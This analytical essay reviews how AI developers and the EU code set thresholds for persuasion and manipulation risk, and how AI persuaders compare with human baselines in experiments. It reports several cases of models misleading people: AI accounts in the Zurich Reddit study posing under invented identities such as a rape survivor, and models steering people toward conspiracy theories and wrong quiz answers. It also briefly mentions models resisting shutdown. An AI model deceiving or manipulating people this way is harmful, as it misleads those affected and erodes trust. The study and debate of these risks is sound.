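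In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but didn't say which ones they failed.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for *Fortune* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI no longer promised to hold back a model for being too persuasive, but according to its post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would still restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigate influence operations.

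OpenAI's criteria are a useful way to examine the case for a threshold, whether or not OpenAI applied them correctly.

A dangerous capability must have a **plausible** path to severe harm, and persuasion meets this test fairly easily. Kowal and colleagues suggest that terrorist groups could use models to radicalise vulnerable people, and that political actors could try to manipulate hundreds of thousands of social media users. Severe harm could also start with one person, such as an engineer at a power company whom a model talks into giving up a password.

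The capability must be **measurable**, meaning that tests of it closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure changes of opinion quite well, because they can try a model on thousands of real people. Inferring the risk of a disaster from those changes is much harder, because the effects fade, the chatbots that most change attitudes may not be the ones that most change actions, and nobody can ethically test whether a model could start a riot.

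A poor test can also make a persuasive model look safe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword without saying the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded from the new model's low score that its persuasive ability posed no significant risk. But Grok 4 was one of the models that greatly increased people's belief in conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues, so a low score in the game evidently doesn't show that a model is bad at persuading people.

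Persuasion can be measured, but the link between those measurements and severe harm is weak. Tests of whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon are also indirect, because developers test knowledge and laboratory skills instead of letting anyone build one. But those skills are at least necessary steps towards a weapon, while changing someone's mind about rent control isn't a necessary step towards any catastrophe.

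OpenAI defines **severe** harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion could do that much harm by helping to start a war, or by turning enough parents against the measles vaccine. But much of what people fear from persuasion doesn't fit the definition. A rigged election, for example, might kill nobody, and the harm it does is hard to express in dollars.

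This mismatch already existed in 2023, when OpenAI worried that a model rated High for persuasion would affect elections but defined catastrophe in terms of deaths, serious harm to people and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could have resolved the mismatch by widening the definition instead of dropping persuasion. The choice depends on how bad it is for an election to stop being fair, which is a moral question that no one can answer by evaluating a model.

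The harm must be **net new**, meaning that nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's definition also counts a harm as new if it was previously impossible on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker, so persuasion isn't ruled out just because propaganda is much older. Lower cost was OpenAI's original reason for tracking persuasion. It also tracks hacking, partly because AI could automate existing kinds of attack and increase their number. If cheaper hacking can be net new on those grounds, cheaper persuasion can be too.

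The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to put it right. This criterion is the best argument for no longer counting persuasion as a dangerous capability. Opinions usually change slowly, opponents can argue back, and most of the AI's effect in the contest with human experts had faded months later. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and has supported state laws on recording where AI content comes from.

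Such laws would help people recognise fake videos, but they would do less about persuasive conversations, which work even on people who know they are talking to an AI. Society also has trouble responding to influence it can't see, and private chats leave little for journalists or opponents to find. Some results, such as a vote or an act of violence, are hard to undo even when the opinion behind them fades. At OpenAI's old Critical level, a response from society would not work, because the model could persuade most of the people who would have to organise it.

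OpenAI could reasonably have decided that ordinary political persuasion fails the last criterion. It's harder to see why the company didn't keep persuasion under study. The 2025 framework added a second list, called "research categories", for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria, and OpenAI promised to work on better tests for them. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list but left persuasion off. Two categories on the list do cover parts of the old persuasion category. "Long-range autonomy" includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and "undermining safeguards" includes deception.

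### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google was adding a capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level", for harmful manipulation. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold and still calls it exploratory.

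A model reaches the threshold if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of interactions.
- It can do so in "identified high stakes contexts".
- The reasonable result would be additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Comparing each new model with a world without generative AI accounts for gradual increases in persuasiveness. If Google compared each model only with the last one, persuasiveness could rise a little with every release and no single model would seem to add much. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model adds little danger if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available.

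If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. Google also recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends the same level of security for models that could greatly help with biological weapons or hacking, and a higher level for models that could automate AI research. Google doesn't recommend the higher level for manipulation because it thinks manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

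Google and OpenAI both expect society to deal with part of the problem, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, while Google tracks manipulation and asks for lighter security than it might otherwise want. Google's response makes more sense, because a company has more time to respond to a harm that develops slowly but still has to notice it.

Although Google's threshold is named for manipulation, it depends more on how much a model changes people than on how it does so. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, but relied mainly on how much the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) called the threshold a new category for "persuasiveness", which fairly describes how Google applies it.

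That assessment used 610 people in Britain and had much the same design as the nine experiments with Gemini. It compared cards listing arguments with chatbots told to persuade people. Google reported that the chatbots beat the cards on most measures but fell far short of the "alert threshold", an early warning that a model may soon reach the critical level. The text of the report doesn't give a figure for that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive Gemini would have to become to reach it. External testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies, but this testing didn't measure how persuasive the model's writing would be.

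The Gemini 3 Pro result is a year old and can't be assumed to hold for more capable models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with its own threat models and independent external testing.

### The European code and the other developers

European rules gave developers another reason to address manipulation. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm. A sample safety framework for companies by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, likewise treats manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

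The code's description covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised targeting at large populations or important decision-makers. "Distortion" suggests that something must be wrong with the influence, but the code lists persuasion itself among the means, so a developer could read the description as covering either manipulation or any very effective persuasion. The code is about what models could do in general, whereas the AI Act itself bans certain manipulative practices.

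OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet this code and a Californian law, covers the risk again. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the 2025 framework, including risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

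But OpenAI still hasn't set a threshold for manipulation. The document describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It has only one short paragraph on manipulation, in which OpenAI writes that its approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Monitoring can reveal misuse that no test before release could. A request for a persuasive article about immigration looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a propaganda office, but the propaganda office may be running hundreds of accounts that push the same message. However, a developer can't monitor a stolen model, or one that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Monitoring also reveals how persuasive a model is only after people have used it on others. A company can both test a model before release and monitor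 its use afterward.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It made no commitments about them because it thought the ability wasn't yet well enough understood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for persuasion. But Anthropic has signed the European code, and so has agreed to assess harmful manipulation. A company can also restrict some persuasion without a threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, mostly refused when Kowal and colleagues asked it to argue for clearly harmful causes.

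| Source | What it covers | Threshold | Does the method matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Persuasion | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion removed | None | Not applicable |
| Google, 2025 and 2026 | Harmful manipulation | Substantial changes in belief and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm | In name, but the test relies mainly on effects |
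| European code, 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Left to each developer | Partly, since it lists deception but also persuasion |
| OpenAI's governance framework | "Strategic distortion of human behavior" | None yet | Unclear |
| xAI, 2026 | Models "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans" | None in the system card | Not in the codeword game |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Highly persuasive models, as a risk to study | None | Not applicable |

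### Should the threshold depend on the method?

A threshold could be content-neutral, so that any sufficiently persuasive model counts as dangerous, or it could count only the ability to manipulate.

The main argument for a content-neutral threshold is that persuasion can do great harm without being manipulative. Suppose a government wants people in a neighbouring country to stop trusting their elections. Its chatbots could describe real irregularities accurately and never mention how rare they are. Testers who counted only tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency would miss this danger. Those tactics also may not make a model more effective. In Google DeepMind's experiments, telling Gemini to manipulate people made no significant difference to their views on policy. With a content-neutral threshold, testers also don't have to agree on borderline cases of manipulation, which experts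 and ordinary raters have failed to do.

The best objection to such a threshold is that it penalises models for explaining things well. A model that gets better at presenting evidence will also get better at talking people out of conspiracy theories, and both improvements bring it closer to the threshold. In an imaginary example on OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard, safeguards reduced a model's persuasiveness from the level of typical human writing to that of a low-quality article. With those safeguards, a parent who asked the model about the HPV vaccine would presumably get a worse explanation too.

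Defenders of a content-neutral threshold can reply that crossing it only triggers safeguards, which needn't make the model worse for everyone. Developers try to block help with biological weapons while still helping biology students. But to do the same for persuasion, they would have to decide which persuasion to block. They would then need to say what makes persuasion bad, a question the threshold was able to avoid.

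The case for a manipulation-specific threshold is that honest argument works better when the evidence supports it, whereas a skilled manipulator can use lies and emotional pressure to move people towards almost any conclusion. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, telling GPT-4o to be truthful mainly weakened its arguments for the false theories. On this view, the ability to manipulate is the dangerous part of persuasion, and developers can restrict it without making their models less informative.

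But even the truthful GPT-4o raised belief in the theories somewhat, because true statements can give a false impression. Under a narrow definition of manipulation, a model could do severe harm this way and stay below the threshold. A wider definition would include misleading selections of facts, but then testers would have to decide which missing facts mattered in thousands of conversations. Google's threshold has the same difficulty in practice. It has "manipulation" in its name, but the main test of whether a model has reached it can't distinguish manipulation from good arguments.

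Developers can resolve part of the disagreement by separating the decision about capability thresholds from the decision about manipulation. A threshold determines when a model is powerful enough to need extra safeguards, so it can depend on the model's effects. Every model, however weak, should be subject to a rule against manipulation. For example, companion apps that beg users not to leave should not be allowed to manipulate lonely people, even though these apps are nowhere near able to swing an election.

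But those effects should be harmful. A developer could test how far a determined user can get a model to move people towards false beliefs or damaging actions, and separately how far it moves them towards well-supported beliefs. Only the first result would count towards the threshold. GPT-4o without its safeguards would do badly on this test, because it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. GPT-5.2 would do much better, because it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote.

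This test works best where the truth is fairly clear, as with chemtrails and most questions about vaccines. It works much less well for tax policy or immigration, where testers have no agreed list of false conclusions and shouldn't let a company write one. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is easier to defend for political persuasion on such topics, because the clearest signs of abuse are who is running the campaign and whether they are hiding it.

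## Which human should an AI be compared with?

When OpenAI graded models by the kind of human persuader they could match, it assumed that people come in fairly clear grades. Calling an AI "superhuman" at persuasion assumes something similar. This causes little trouble in chess, because a program either beats the world champion or doesn't. But a brilliant car seller may be hopeless at writing speeches, and both the car seller and a good speechwriter may do badly when they have to type to a stranger. How an AI rates therefore depends on the baseline, meaning whatever researchers compare its effect with.

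### Choices inside a baseline

To test whether the vaccination chatbot is more persuasive than a human, researchers could compare it with a random adult, an amateur paid for results, a nurse who talks to families about vaccination every week, or the most persuasive paediatrician in the country. They also have to choose a channel. Typing to a stranger puts the nurse at a disadvantage that the chatbot doesn't have, because she can't use her voice, her uniform or the years she has known a family.

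Liu, Salvi and colleagues warn in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that an AI may look more persuasive than it is if the humans it is compared with have no reason to try. Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, such as a higher rating, a booking or a vaccination, and whether to measure it the same afternoon or six months later.

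Researchers must also choose whether to tell listeners that they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. In the earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, the conversations persuaded people whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI, so the effect of that belief may depend on the topic.

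The setting can matter more than the persuader's skill. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. Over eight weeks, one chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The natural human comparison for the quiet chatbot is a colleague who makes occasional remarks over lunch, while the open one is more like a canvasser who has already been invited in.

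### Early comparisons

The first tests mostly compared pieces of writing. Anthropic found in 2024 that Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as its human baseline, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026).

In a safety report on its o3-mini model, OpenAI (2025) used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. OpenAI collected old posts with persuasive human replies, had its models write replies to the same posts, and asked people to rate both kinds from 1 to 5. Three of its models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI's threshold for calling a model clearly superhuman was a score far above the 95th.

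This percentile is the chance that a random reply from the model gets a higher rating than a random human reply, not the model's rank among people. A model could beat nine human replies in ten and still lose every time to the same few gifted writers. The raters also judged how persuasive an argument looked, rather than whether it changed their own minds.

EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* reports a later experiment on live debates, by Francesco Salvi and others at the Swiss university. When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, they were far more likely to change their opinion than people who debated a human. The human debaters had no financial reason to win.

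Liu and colleagues, a team that included Salvi and Philipp Schoenegger, paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Unlike the human persuaders, Claude became less persuasive over repeated exchanges.

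*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined that experiment with six other studies, for a total of 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The results behind this apparent parity varied far more than chance would explain. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The humans were crowd workers in some studies, a public health authority in another and the writers of real propaganda in a third. An average over such different comparisons doesn't describe any of them. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies, but with only twelve results,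 that figure could easily be too high.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on the real r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a set of language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. An account that looked human then posted the winning reply, usually after about 15 minutes. In one of three versions of the test, a model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

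The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the general ones 17%, those from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9%, and those from human commenters 3%. The researchers ranked the personalised version above 99% of regular users and 98% of experts, whom they defined as regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The rank overstates how persuasive the accounts were, since even the best version failed more than four times out of five. The human figure of 3% includes careless replies, whereas the AI accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because the posts were later deleted.

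Linch notes that GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test, and takes the higher rank on Reddit as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. They may, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared users by their overall success rate. If most users succeed about 3% of the time, an account that succeeds 17% of the time will rank near the top, even though most of its replies fail.

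The accounts also used false identities. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A bot can invent whatever experience suits the post, which an honest person can't do. The draft doesn't separate the replies with invented identities from the rest, so readers can't tell how much of the accounts' success came from better arguments.

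The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and said they had checked every comment for harm. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers had told the model in its instructions that users had consented. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments authorised by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

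Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. At first it defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that within days the university announced that the results would not be published, and that Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal action.

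The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same forum using downloaded posts, without experimenting on unwitting people. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's test couldn't show whether any poster would have changed their mind. Linch finds the Zurich result more realistic because the accounts behaved badly, as people who use AI for harmful persuasion will. Ethical experiments will always have trouble matching that realism.

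### Champions and canvassers

In the contest that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, 6,923 people agreed to take part. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed British policies with either a human or one of several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which.

The table gives the results for attitudes, pooled over those three experiments and measured against a neutral chat. The AI's own effect was about 12.9 points.

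| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

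The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies everyone argued about. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

Talent made a clear difference, but professional experience didn't always. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over a career but did about as well as the talented amateurs. A professional baseline isn't necessarily harder to beat than an amateur one, especially when the professionals are working in an unfamiliar medium.

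Averages could still hide one exceptionally persuasive person. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance.

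The researchers then tried to help the humans. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They came back with longer messages and more facts, but the improvement in their results was only one point and could have been luck. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is the AI's lead over the debaters within the first experiment, so it differs from the pooled figure of 4.6.)

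Limiting the AI to human speed and length worked better. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, which fits the evidence on claim density.

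Some of the humans' slowness came from the rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign would give its staff a file of prepared answers. It could also give them an AI to draft replies, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The phrase "more than three times as effective" compares these increases, not total donations, which include money people would have given anyway.

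Linch thinks the study overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. The firm's record supports this objection. It had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The canvassers were experienced in persuading people to give their own money, which is a different and harder task than persuading them to share a bonus they have just received.

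### Five to ten months later

The effects of the AI and the humans had both mostly faded by September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered the follow-up survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 when measured as a difference, but rose from less than two to nearly five when measured as a ratio. The difference is the better guide, because dividing by a number so close to zero can make almost any advantage look enormous.

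### Four baselines, four answers

With the same models and mostly the same data, "is it superhuman?" has at least four reasonable answers.

| Baseline | Result | Is the AI superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adult in a text chat | AI ahead by 8.2 points | It is better than the average person, which many people are too |
| Coached champion debaters in a text chat | AI ahead by 4.1 points, and no individual clearly better | Yes, at this task |
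| The same debaters, with the AI held to their speed and length | A tie | No |
| A professional working face to face | Not tested | Unknown |

The second baseline suits a campaign manager who is deciding whether to hire people or use AI to answer text messages. That comparison should include the AI's speed, because the AI will always be fast in practice. The third suits someone who wonders whether AI has found a kind of argument that humans can't resist. The tie suggests that it hasn't, and that it makes familiar kinds of arguments but produces far more of them.

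The missing fourth comparison matters because the effects of face-to-face persuasion can last unusually long. In a 2016 experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in person, or when talking to someone who already knows and trusts them. They also cite studies in which video added little to text, so the human advantage may be smaller than most people would guess.

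Linch compares AI with humans on a much broader set of skills, including building relationships, holding mass attention and founding ideologies. Someone like Bill Clinton in a room full of voters is at the top of this scale. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion on paper but sees no evidence of this in real-world use. Both views are compatible with the result of the contest with the debaters, because winning a 14-minute chat is only a small part of what Clinton could do.

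### Better than a human, or fairer?

None of these comparisons shows whether the persuasion was legitimate. The Zurich accounts would have wronged the people they lied to even if they had ranked in the 10th percentile for persuasiveness. They failed to persuade most posters, and those who kept their opinions may still have read a stranger's story about a rape that never happened.

Being no more manipulative than a human is a weak defence of a chatbot, because humans include con artists and the salespeople whom consumer law exists to restrain. Researchers also choose human baselines for their effectiveness, not their honesty. Competitive debaters, for example, learn to argue for whichever side they are given. Paying persuaders by results makes the test of ability fairer, but it also gives them a reason to distort the facts. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the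 humans and others were far less accurate, so beating the humans does not show whether a model won fairly.

The choice of human can bias a moral comparison as much as it can bias a comparison of skill. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague is more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, who may be at least as quick as a chatbot to take their side.

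Comparing an AI with humans is indirectly relevant to whether its persuasion is legitimate. Societies let advocates argue one side partly because somebody else can answer them. If even champion debaters can't match an AI in a text conversation, a volunteer for the other side probably can't either, and letting opponents reply, the usual remedy, works less well. This is a reason to hold the AI's methods to a higher standard, but it isn't evidence that those methods are unfair.

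### The influence that the AI replaces

Tappin argues that to learn whether chatbots harm society, we should compare them with whatever people would have encountered otherwise. Medical researchers do this when they test a new drug against the existing treatment instead of a placebo. For political persuasion, the alternative might be an email, a video advertisement, a canvasser or nothing. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots have any advantage over video advertisements.

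The same approach applies to the quality of persuasion. Chatbots that argue for a side make false claims, but political advertisements also contain a lot of spin. If a somewhat misleading chatbot replaces a very misleading advertisement, voters may be better informed.

Two parents might talk to version B of the vaccination chatbot, which gives only facts that favour the vaccine. One would otherwise have spent the evening on a forum where people claim the vaccine causes infertility. The other would have asked the family doctor, who would have gone through the side effects. The chatbot leaves the first parent better informed and the second worse informed, although both are told the same thing.

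This is the right way to estimate outcome harm, but it is a poor test of process harm. A chatbot that tells two lies where a telephone salesman would have told ten is an improvement, but it has still lied twice when the company running it could have told no lies at all. The standard also drops as the alternative becomes more dishonest, until almost anything looks acceptable. As Tappin admits, researchers know little about what chatbots are replacing. As more people use them, the alternative to one chatbot may be another chatbot.

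### Fair argument as the standard

The alternative is to compare the AI with the ideal of rational persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, emphasises that people must be able to inspect the reasons and reject them. Tappin says that a chatbot which changed votes with entirely accurate information and reasonable arguments would not be obviously harmful, though he calls this "a high bar". Hardly any human campaign would meet it, which is a reason to be patient with small failures but not to lower the standard, just as people don't judge a surgeon's honesty by comparing it with the average surgeon's.

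Fair argument should also work better for true conclusions than for false ones. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing this, because every question had a right answer. People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did.

Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it steered people toward the right answer, by 3.5 points, and when it misled them, by 10.3 points. By the standard of fair argument, the larger lead counts against it. The difference may be partly because people chose the right answer so often with a human that Claude had little room to do better. Even so, an evaluator who reported only the overall lead of 7.6 points would have combined a useful ability with a harmful one.

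To apply this standard to the vaccination chatbot, researchers could give a control group of parents a balanced briefing, checked by doctors, and see what they conclude from the main facts on both sides. If the chatbot left parents much more certain than the briefing did, the researchers would have reason to look for what it had exaggerated or left out.

A briefing can't supply a correct answer about rent control or nuclear disarmament, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about what matters. But reviewers can check whether a chatbot meets the duties of an honest advocate, and those checks are the same whether it is more or less persuasive than a human.

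## Does scale alone change the verdict?

A doctor who honestly explains the HPV vaccine to one parent does nothing wrong, and that doesn't change if she puts the same explanation in a leaflet that a million parents read. Likewise, a chatbot that gives version A, the balanced facts, to a million parents seems to need no more justification than one that gives it to a single parent. Each parent gets the same reasons, is equally free to reject them, and is treated no worse because others had the same conversation.

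This is a good answer to the vague feeling that mass persuasion by machines must be sinister. But an act that is permissible once is not always permissible a million times. One person can cut across a lawn without harming it, while a million people would turn it to mud. Anyone who objects to scale has to identify something that a million honest conversations would damage but one would leave intact.

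### Small effects add up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to hurt one victim severely by pressing a button a thousand times. Now each torturer instead presses a button that increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, the torturers cause as much suffering as before. Parfit thought they still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong for the effects it has together with other acts.

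The small effect on each voter therefore doesn't excuse a campaign that misleads a million of them. The campaign has even less excuse than the torturers, who each did a thousandth of the damage, because it is responsible for every conversation.

Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny risks that many people run. Suppose a medicine has a serious side effect in one child in 100,000. A nurse who leaves this out when talking to a parent will almost certainly never see the consequences. If a chatbot leaves it out when talking to a million parents and they all go ahead, about ten children will have a serious side effect that their parents weren't warned about.

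In both cases, though, something was already wrong with each conversation. Scale multiplies whatever harm or good a conversation does, so a million honest, helpful conversations do a great deal of good. Elections are a partial exception, because a shift in votes too small to notice on any one street can change the government. Even so, elections are supposed to work in a way that lets honest persuasion tip the result.

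### What low cost removes

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided a case in which police had tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito observed that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical rather than legal. Police rarely followed anyone for a month because it took too many officers.

Rules about persuasion relied on similar limits. The law didn't have to stop campaigns from holding a long private conversation with every voter, because no campaign could afford to. Human persuaders also have consciences. A campaign that wants to spread an ugly lie to ten thousand households in person has to find people willing to tell it, any of whom might talk to a journalist, while a campaign using a chatbot needs only a few people who know the plan.

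This problem comes from low cost and the loss of those human helpers, not from scale. A party with ten thousand principled volunteers can persuade at scale without creating the problem. The argument is a reason for legislators to check whether the old rules still protect people, but it doesn't show that the newly affordable conversations are wrong. Few people now regret that printing also made persuasion much cheaper.

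### One source, the same mistakes

Suppose ten thousand doctors each have a slight bias for or against some treatment, which typically shifts their patients' opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale. If the biases are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out, and the average shift across all the patients is typically about 5 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.05 points. If one chatbot with a 5-point bias advises all of those patients instead, the average shifts by the full 5 points, a hundred times as much, even though no individual patient is misled more than before. Patients are also less likely to discover the bias by comparing the advice they got, because they all heard the same thing.

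This can happen without dishonesty, since even a careful and sincere source makes mistakes. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have been getting facts about voting wrong while millions of Americans turn to them for election information. A popular assistant that gets closing times wrong can mislead voters all over the country, many more than an official who makes the same mistake at one polling station.

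A shared source also gives outsiders a single target. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), American campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots tell voters about candidates. The chief technology officer of Run for Something, which recruits liberal-leaning candidates, thinks they have "an immense amount of control" over this.

Scale contributes to the harm here, because distorting a country's opinion takes both a common biased source and a large audience. A biased source with a dozen listeners can't do it, and neither can a million conversations spread across thousands of independently biased sources. National broadcasters and popular textbooks pose the same problem, which is one reason people hold them to higher standards than someone talking in a pub. However, the owner of a common source can correct a mistake for everyone at once.

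### Who controls the system

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect persuasive power to move to whoever has money, personal data and AI expertise. A party that now needs thousands of enthusiastic supporters might need only a large enough budget. They also warn that banning companies from using persuasive AI could leave it to governments and criminals.

Giving everyone equal access wouldn't fully solve this. In their paper on the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building the best systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, which is welcome. But a company could use the same control to make its model argue weakly for a tax on AI companies, and both sides of the tax debate might be using that model.

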